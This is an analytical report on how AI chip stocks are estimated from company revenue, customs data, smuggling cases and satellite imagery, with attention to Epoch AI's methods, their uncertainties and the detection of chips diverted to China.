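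The price is an unreliable input because a sale often includes other equipment, a problem that also led SIPRI to avoid prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. But most buyers get them in racks of 72 with processors and networking equipment, and estimates of the price per chip in these racks range from $36,000 to $49,000. Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI calls its final price range a "somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

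### Companies that disclose less

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production, so the researchers use Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2024 financial year. Its managers said that custom processors made up 65 to 70 percent of its AI revenue, which implies roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion for the year. Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, a figure that is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

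TPUs had no market price in those years, so the researchers estimate what each model costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. For the TPU v7, they estimate a production cost of about $5,000 and a price of about $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50 percent more chips for the same money.

The mix of models matters even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) revised its assumptions about Broadcom's profits and about when Google had switched from one TPU model to the next. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36 percent. Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue has since become harder to isolate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as well as Google.

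Amazon doesn't publish quarterly revenue for its Trainium chips, but it told investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or in operation. Epoch AI takes that number as the total and uses analysts' estimates to spread it over 2024 and 2025.

The researchers have no revenue figures for Huawei, so they combine other people's estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the investment firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000. The researchers settled on about 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gave the most detail. They suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely in China, without imported parts. If they are wrong, their estimate could be four times the true number.

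Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count. The company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report gives 117,436 units sold in 2025. After removing an estimated 7,200 small chips for other devices, the researchers count about 110,000 AI chips. Outsiders can learn less about Huawei's sales, although Huawei sells far more and would matter more in a Chinese declaration.

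### Testing the estimates

The best test of the Nvidia estimates comes from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed in late 2025 how many chips it had shipped outside China through October. He gave 4 million for Hopper and 6 million for Blackwell, but the Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it equals 3 million chips. The last two rows of the table add the generations together, and the final row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s.

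| Shipped outside China through October 2025 | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both generations, chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both generations, H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million pieces of silicon, not 6 million. Epoch AI also thinks the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

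The model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Huang said Hopper had earned $100 billion, while the researchers' split of Nvidia's revenue implies about $126 billion. If $18 billion of this came from Blackwell instead, the model's estimate would be about 3 million Blackwell chips. The remaining $108 billion would work out to about $27,000 for each of Nvidia's 4 million Hopper chips, which is a plausible price. But Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific, so an error of $18 billion would be surprising.

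Alternatively, the model's Blackwell prices may be too high. The model would match Nvidia's number if the average chip had cost about $33,000 instead of about $39,000, and buyers may have chosen more of the cheaper versions than the researchers assumed. The researchers did not resolve the difference.

The close match between Epoch AI's Hopper count and Nvidia's isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI adjusted its model toward Nvidia's number. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a coding error that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Similarly, an entry in SIPRI's list can't independently confirm a government's return if SIPRI corrected the entry to match that return.

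Amazon's disclosure was a harder test, because the researchers had published their estimate first. In early January 2026, they estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of Amazon's data centers. In a note in Epoch AI's dataset, they said they were relatively confident that the true number was above 2 million. A month later Amazon reported 1.4 million, which meant the estimate had been about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. The researchers adopted Amazon's figure in March.

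An earlier forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley came closer. In February 2025, it predicted production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on the capacity that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had allocated to them. This fits well with 1.4 million over two years. The result shows the value of a source that doesn't depend on the same assumptions, though one success doesn't prove that forecasts based on supplier data are generally better.

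### Is the seller's statement an independent check?

The researchers can use Nvidia's statement to test their assumptions about prices and models, but it is a poor check on Nvidia itself, because the company supplied both the revenue and the chip count. Securities laws give a listed company strong reasons not to invent sales, but they don't prevent confusion over definitions, as with Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwells.

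The same limit would apply to a government's declaration. If the United States declared its chip exports using Nvidia's figures, and the estimate used to check them also relied on Nvidia's accounts, a match would mainly show that the government had copied the numbers correctly.

The accounts of Nvidia's suppliers would provide a more independent check. Epoch AI also uses the revenue of TSMC and the memory manufacturers to estimate the world's supply of the silicon wafers and memory that AI chips require. But it relies on its own estimates of chip sales to calculate how much of this supply the chips used. Comparing supply with use could show that a chip count was too high for the available materials, but could not easily show that one was too low, because the wafers also go into other products.

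### The H100-equivalent and the TIV

The H100-equivalent compares every chip with the H100, which can perform up to 1.979 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit number is a short, imprecise format that developers now widely use for AI, and "dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros. The formula is:

H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

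A B200 can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. The 201,198 B200s in the earlier example therefore count as about 508,000 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1.299 × 10^15, so each counts as 0.66 H100e.

The next table compares these values with the prices Epoch AI uses. The prices for the Trainium2 and the TPU v7 are estimates of what Amazon and Google pay for their own chips.

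| Chip | H100e per chip | Approximate price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | $12,000 | $5,000 |

Like SIPRI's TIV, the H100-equivalent (H100e) allows different items to be added together without relying on what the buyer paid. It is much easier to check than the TIV, because anyone with a chip's specifications can recalculate its H100e, while SIPRI doesn't publish the comparisons behind its values. The H100e can still be uncertain for Chinese chips. For example, Huawei's 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C isn't public, so the researchers assume it is twice the 16-bit rating.

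The unit measures only peak speed, whereas SIPRI considers several features of a weapon. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e, but according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and can move data about 43 percent faster. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the bottleneck. In other work, a chip with a high rating may spend much of its time waiting for data.

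The counts also leave out networking and software. Thousands of chips with slow connections between them count the same as thousands with fast connections, and a chip with unreliable software counts at its full speed, which its users may never reach.

The price per H100e can vary widely between chips. Nvidia slowed down the H20 to comply with American export rules for China, and Chinese buyers paid more than three times as much per H100e for it as other buyers paid for the H100. They may have had few alternatives, or the H20 may have had useful qualities that H100e doesn't measure.

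In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index for inference (running finished models) that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two governments that agreed on which chips existed could therefore still disagree about how fast computing power was growing if they used different measures.

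SIPRI gives used weapons a lower value than new ones, but Epoch AI counts old chips at full value, including those that have broken or gone out of service. This error matters little while sales grow so quickly, but it would increase if growth slowed.

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, the companies that Epoch AI tracks had sold chips totaling about 20 million H100e, more than half of them that year. Its researchers think the chips they leave out make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. The omitted chips include Meta's and Microsoft's own designs and those of several startups.

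Assigning these sales to owners requires more estimates. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies. For instance, analysts attributed about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data center products made up about 88 percent of total revenue, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21 percent.

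Buyers' investment figures provide a rough check. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's investment budget while Meta was spending heavily on AI. That seemed unlikely, so the researchers raised their estimate to about 13 percent. Statements by buyers are rare and hard to use. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated it had bought 224,000, and Meta never confirmed either number.

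Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner, with around 25 percent of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's share.

On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count in these data. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without subtracting them from "Other", the category for all remaining owners. The mistake added about 1 million H100e, or around 5 percent, to the world total. It may explain why an Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at only about two-thirds, since a 71 percent share falls to 68 percent if the total is 5 percent too large. Anyone who compared the ownership total with the sales total could have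 noticed the error.

The ownership figures for the end of 2025 may describe less than half of the chips that exist a year later. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would sell about 25 million H100e in 2026, more than in all previous years combined. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter.

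### Who uses them

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, while Google and Meta divide theirs between AI laboratories and other parts of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|
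| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30 percent of the total sold by then. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how their parent companies divide the chips.

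Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. It assumes that OpenAI's cloud providers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as everyone else, and calculates how many chips that much electricity could power. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the rental price of chips, is 6 percent lower, at 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024 the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from electricity and 506,000 from spending.

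The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate of its capacity relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That is almost three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The researchers also say that OpenAI's figure could be wrong.

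### Where the chips are

Company accounts give little information about which country a chip is in. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip to its immediate customer, which may be a company that builds servers for somebody else. The server can then go to a data center in another country without another entry in Nvidia's accounts. This is one reason Epoch AI leaves location out of its ownership data. Its "China" category covers chips that Chinese companies own in any country, but not computing power they rent abroad.

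Revenue can indicate where chips went if they were made for a single market. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so the chip's $4.6 billion in revenue in one quarter of 2025 is good evidence that the buyers were based there. Revenue from chips that Nvidia sells worldwide doesn't show where the buyers are. The accounts also don't reveal smuggling, because the seller records only the first sale, so in April 2026 the researchers had to add a separate estimate for smuggled chips.

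Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. A state that declared every chip on its territory would have to include any of these stored there, so an accurate declaration could exceed an estimate based on sales. Chips that Nvidia has delivered may also take weeks or months to begin operating in a data center.

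These gaps matter less for the world total than for any one country's share. If Microsoft bought 100,000 B200s and installed them in Ireland instead of the United States, American holdings would be about 250,000 H100e lower and Irish holdings higher by the same amount, but Nvidia's revenue and Microsoft's estimated share of it would be the same.

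## Following chips across borders through customs records and diversion cases

A chip maker's accounts rarely show which country a chip ends up in, but customs offices record goods as they cross a border. In October 2026, Epoch AI used these records to build the AI Chip Imports explorer, the closest counterpart to SIPRI's arms transfers database. The explorer estimates each country's share of the world's chips, while SIPRI lists individual deals. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

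Customs data work better for AI chips than for arms because companies package nearly all advanced chips in Taiwan, enclosing the finished silicon so that it can be mounted on a circuit board. Almost every advanced chip used elsewhere must therefore leave Taiwan first, as 何 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The report wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, but its main figures match Epoch AI's own. It also reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. If China has 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

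A chip may cross several borders before anyone switches it on. One packaged in Taiwan might go into a server in Mexico and then to a data center in Texas, and adding up every country's imports would count it twice. An estimate of where chips end up has to subtract the ones that leave again:

chips kept = chips imported + chips made at home − chips exported

Smuggling distorts estimates most when analysts subtract re-exports from imports. Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips and records the re-export of 60,000, while another 10,000 leave under a false label. Analysts would calculate that the country kept 40,000 chips, a third more than the 30,000 that remain, and might not count the other 10,000 in the country that received them. Public trade statistics also usually give a shipment's value without naming the chip, so analysts have to assume a price to estimate the number of chips, and prices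 can differ greatly between chips.

Customs records don't cover chips that never cross a border, so the estimate of China's share also depends on uncertain estimates of Chinese production. If Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 instead of 800,000, China's total would be as much as 460,000 H100e lower.

Epoch AI's earlier study of smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a rough check on the 10 percent. It estimates that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of the 20 million that companies had sold worldwide. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the same institute made both estimates and probably used the same figures for Chinese production. If the true Chinese total were 500,000 H100e lower, China's share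 would fall by only two or three percentage points, but the estimate of China's holdings would be off by a quarter.

The product codes in trade statistics are too broad to isolate AI chips, as World Trade Atlas, a website that analyzes trade data, warns. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, to represent AI chips, and code 847180, for certain computers and related equipment, to represent servers. Imports under the first code totaled $304 billion in 2023, but that includes processors for ordinary electronics. World Trade Atlas also notes that BACI, a widely used trade dataset, includes Taiwan, the most important exporter, in a group called "Other Asia", which hides its exports. American codes are more detailed. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, an economics paper, uses a language model to match ten-digit US codes to the equipment in AI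 data centers, and finds that such products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. It also identifies Mexico as a major partner for both imports and exports, which makes re-exports important. Even correct totals can be puzzling. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* notes that South Korea, one of the world's most important chip makers, buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there.

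### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz published this comparison in September 2026 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Researchers run the same kind of cross-check on the UN Register, but this one uses customs declarations, which companies file for each shipment.

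Some possible explanations are innocent. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. Without anyone lying, a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a trader in Hong Kong could appear as a Malaysian product in China's statistics and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. The server might not even contain a restricted chip. An exporter and an importer can also put the same machine under different product codes. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but that typically adds only a few percent and could not explain a sixfold difference. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January also make little difference to totals over two years.

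Smugglers may have given Malaysian customs a false description and Chinese customs a true one. US export controls apply to the chips in Malaysia, but selling them inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI, so a Chinese importer has much less to hide. Since July 2025, Malaysian exporters have had another reason to mislabel the chips. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia needs a permit and must notify the government at least 30 days ahead.

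Malaysian customs officers have since found shipments that fit this pattern. On October 15, 2026, they seized 30 AI servers in the free trade zone of the country's main airport. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reports that the servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, which officials did not name, with papers that described them as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a group behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June in which customs seized 72 servers.

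These seizures show that the method exists, but they don't establish that it accounts for the $3.2 billion gap. That amount equals about 260 shipments of the size seized in October, or between two and three every week for two years. That is a lot for airport smuggling on this scale, but a few large dealers could move as much with bigger loads. In one American case, prosecutors allege that a single scheme diverted $2.5 billion of servers.

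If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers with the same mix of chips as in that case, they would contain about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. The number would be lower if some of the servers were ordinary ones, or if the Chinese importers declared black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

Export records from a third country, Taiwan, help put the gap in proportion. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. March 2025 was probably unusual, because buyers were rushing to beat a planned American rule on chip exports. At that month's rate, though, the whole two-year gap equals less than two months of Taiwanese shipments. Malaysia could therefore have been a large smuggling route even if most of the computers it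 received stayed in its data centers.

The cross-check is more useful here because the two sides have different incentives, unlike Russia and Belarus in the case of their undeclared tanks. It would fail if Chinese importers also began mislabeling servers, or if China stopped publishing the figures.

The dispute has become expensive for Malaysia. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that possible new American controls were threatening the country's data center boom, and that bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned projects had stalled. Malaysia's government now has a strong interest in showing that its export records are reliable, but also in favoring the innocent explanations.

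### Tracing single shipments and purchases

Investigators can sometimes learn more from one shipment than from a national total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers for its report *Covert Compute*. It found in the government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

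These purchase records identify the final user, which customs statistics do not. They also come from buyers, so they don't depend on what an exporter admitted. But 56 chips is very few compared with the roughly 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved into China in 2025. Private companies that buy smuggled chips don't have to publish their contracts, and C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly.

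In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China in 2023–25. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which would not buy many top-end servers. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem. This is very likely right, because searching for chips by name finds only shipments whose records name them, and would miss cases like the servers described as "electric components" that Malaysia seized.

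Product labels in customs records can be unreliable even when they look honest. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, followed two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in February and March 2025, on a trail that led to an AI hub in Chengdu, China. One label read "A100 GPU baseboard". The other read "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but no such product exists, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming chips and the H100 is a data center chip. The crate may have held H100s that a clerk described badly, gaming cards that a seller was passing off as better chips, or something else. Investigators using trade data have only the words on the form to go on, whereas Conflict Armament Research can examine the markings on a recovered missile.

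### Reconciling Megaspeed's chips

The largest discrepancy for a single company involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a subsidiary in Malaysia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used records from ImportGenius, a trade data company, to show that the subsidiary quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under sanctions for supplying technology to China's military.

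In reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Bloomberg later compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's catalog of the servers at Megaspeed's data centers. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100s if most of them were Blackwells.

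The import figure looks reasonable, because $4.6 billion divided by 136,000 is about $34,000 per chip, close to what Epoch AI assumes for a B200. Nvidia's catalog is harder to interpret. The missing chips could have gone to China, but they could also have been in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Megaspeed could have resold some to a buyer allowed to have them. The two figures would also differ if Nvidia finished its catalog before the last imports arrived.

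Subtracting one total from the other cannot rule out any of these explanations. A list of serial numbers would be more informative, because it would identify which chips were missing and when Nvidia had sold them. The 50,000 figure is also an allegation from journalism. Epoch AI treats it as weaker evidence than an indictment, and its model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

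Ownership records can raise suspicion, but they don't show where chips are. C4ADS concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. A company with Chinese owners can still keep its servers in Malaysia, and American rules generally allow it to rent them to Chinese customers.

Even a completed inspection confirms only where a server is on the day of the visit, and someone could move it the following week. In another case on Epoch AI's list, a broker who used the name William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

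### What the known cases add up to

Epoch AI's smuggling study, published in April 2026, begins with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from US indictments and investigative journalism. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two of the cases account for 90 percent of that computing power.

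| Case | Alleged H100e | Range the model allows, before a general discount |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | 141,000 | 70,000–141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 0–111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| Total | About 280,000 | About 100,000–280,000 |

The ranges in the last column are conversions of Epoch AI's limits for the two large cases. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically describe only $510 million of servers as reaching China, in April and May 2025. But they also allege that the front company diverted most of the servers and could not have stored or used so many. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion went to China. It then discounts every case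 because many of the allegations are still unproven.

Researchers disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum for the true total. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that they do. Epoch AI says the known cases set neither a minimum nor a maximum, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI's argument is stronger. If prosecutors could prove only half of the Supermicro case and Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the known cases would amount to about 100,000 H100e. But Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. Its own model doesn't justify that much confidence, because the model's 90% confidence interval starts at 290,000.

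### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI built two models to estimate how much chip smuggling has gone unnoticed. One follows chips as they leave legal supply chains, and the other measures the market for them in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree. Both models exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The diversion model discounts the alleged smuggling cases for doubtful claims, then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that reporters and authorities have found. Its median estimate is about 530,000 H100e (90% CI 180,000 to 1.6 million), with a median detection rate of about 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives roughly 130,000 H100e of known smuggling after the discounts. The table keeps that amount fixed and changes only the detection rate.

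| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 165,000 |

This one assumption changes the total by a factor of eight, nearly the whole width of the model's published interval. The Georgetown researchers make the same point by comparing smuggling to an iceberg, where it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent is under water. By this calculation, the total is 265,000 H100e at 50 percent and 1.3 million at 90 percent.

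There is little direct evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI was influenced by studies that put detection at about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the accounts and find earlier shipments. That reasoning is sensible for large dealers who leave invoices, but less convincing for the many small sellers that reporters found in China, who may be caught with one load and no records.

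Epoch AI's study also gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5. The footnote probably describes the model more accurately. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution for the number of Chinese dealers. If it also used one here, the median would be the square root of the product of the range's two ends, which is 24.5 percent for the footnote's range and 28 percent for the main text's. The discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, since a detection rate of 80 percent implies a quarter less smuggling than one of 60 percent.

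The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, and much of its evidence comes from American newspapers. In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that there were more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

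Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers (90% CI) each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips (95% CI) in 2024. Multiplying values near the middle of these ranges, 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and dividing by that share raises the total to around 146,000. The full model gives a higher figure because a few very large dealers can raise the total far more than small dealers lower it.

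The model allows for even larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in that period, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million worth. Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of dealers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them.

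Counting dealers can overstate the number of chips. Two brokers may advertise the same servers, or one may sell to the other, and either way the model would count the chips twice. A store that claims to have H100s may not have any. Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty in the number of dealers and their sales, but reporters had spoken to only a fraction of the sellers they listed.

The resale model's median is about 700,000 H100e (90% CI 230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging randomly drawn results from each, with more weight on diversion. This gives 660,000 H100e (90% CI 290,000 to 1.6 million). The combined figure is closer to the resale median, even though the resale model has less weight, because both models occasionally produce very large numbers and a high draw from either pulls the average up. For example, averaging 300,000 with 1.5 million gives 900,000.

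Averaging also raises the low end of the interval to 290,000, above the low end of both models. That would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, since both would seldom be too low at once, but the models share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases, all small, appear on both lists. More importantly, the *Financial Times* often found Supermicro servers on sale in China, and some of these may be the same machines that the indictment describes. The combined interval is therefore probably too narrow, especially at the low end.

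### How far the estimates are independent

Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the median estimates, with 90% confidence intervals.

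| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
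| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The two-year medians are not exact sums of the annual ones, because the median of a sum usually differs from the sum of the medians.

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates both draw on the CNAS one. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its range for the number of dealers in 2024 and most of its range for sales per dealer from CNAS, so an error in either range would affect all three estimates. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, also commented on Epoch AI's draft. Epoch AI's main new evidence comes from the diversion indictments, which give quantities that the earlier dealer counts did not use.

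Epoch AI's two-year estimate is 23 percent higher than the earlier ones in number of chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved more powerful models. For 2024, it puts Hopper chips at about 83 percent of the total, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumes about half were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* both support a large share of Blackwells, but Epoch AI also assumes that 80 percent of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s, and those chips may not be missing.

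The Malaysian trade gap is a more independent test of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate because Epoch AI published the gap five months later. The gap represents at most about 180,000 H100e, unless the missing servers held a more powerful mix of chips than those in the Supermicro case. If smuggling explains all of it, this one route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025, or 40 percent of its earlier median, so either total could be right. The gap also cannot simply be added to the known cases, because some of the servers China recorded may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

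## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Customs records can show a chip entering a country, but not where it ends up running. But thousands of AI chips together need a lot of electricity and cooling, and most of the equipment that provides these is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate a data center's computing power.

Epoch AI opened its data center database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. The database now covers 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts (GW). IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. With those overheads, the sites could draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

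### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post, rather than from satellite images. They learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They knew only that the buildings were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area and found a large stretch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

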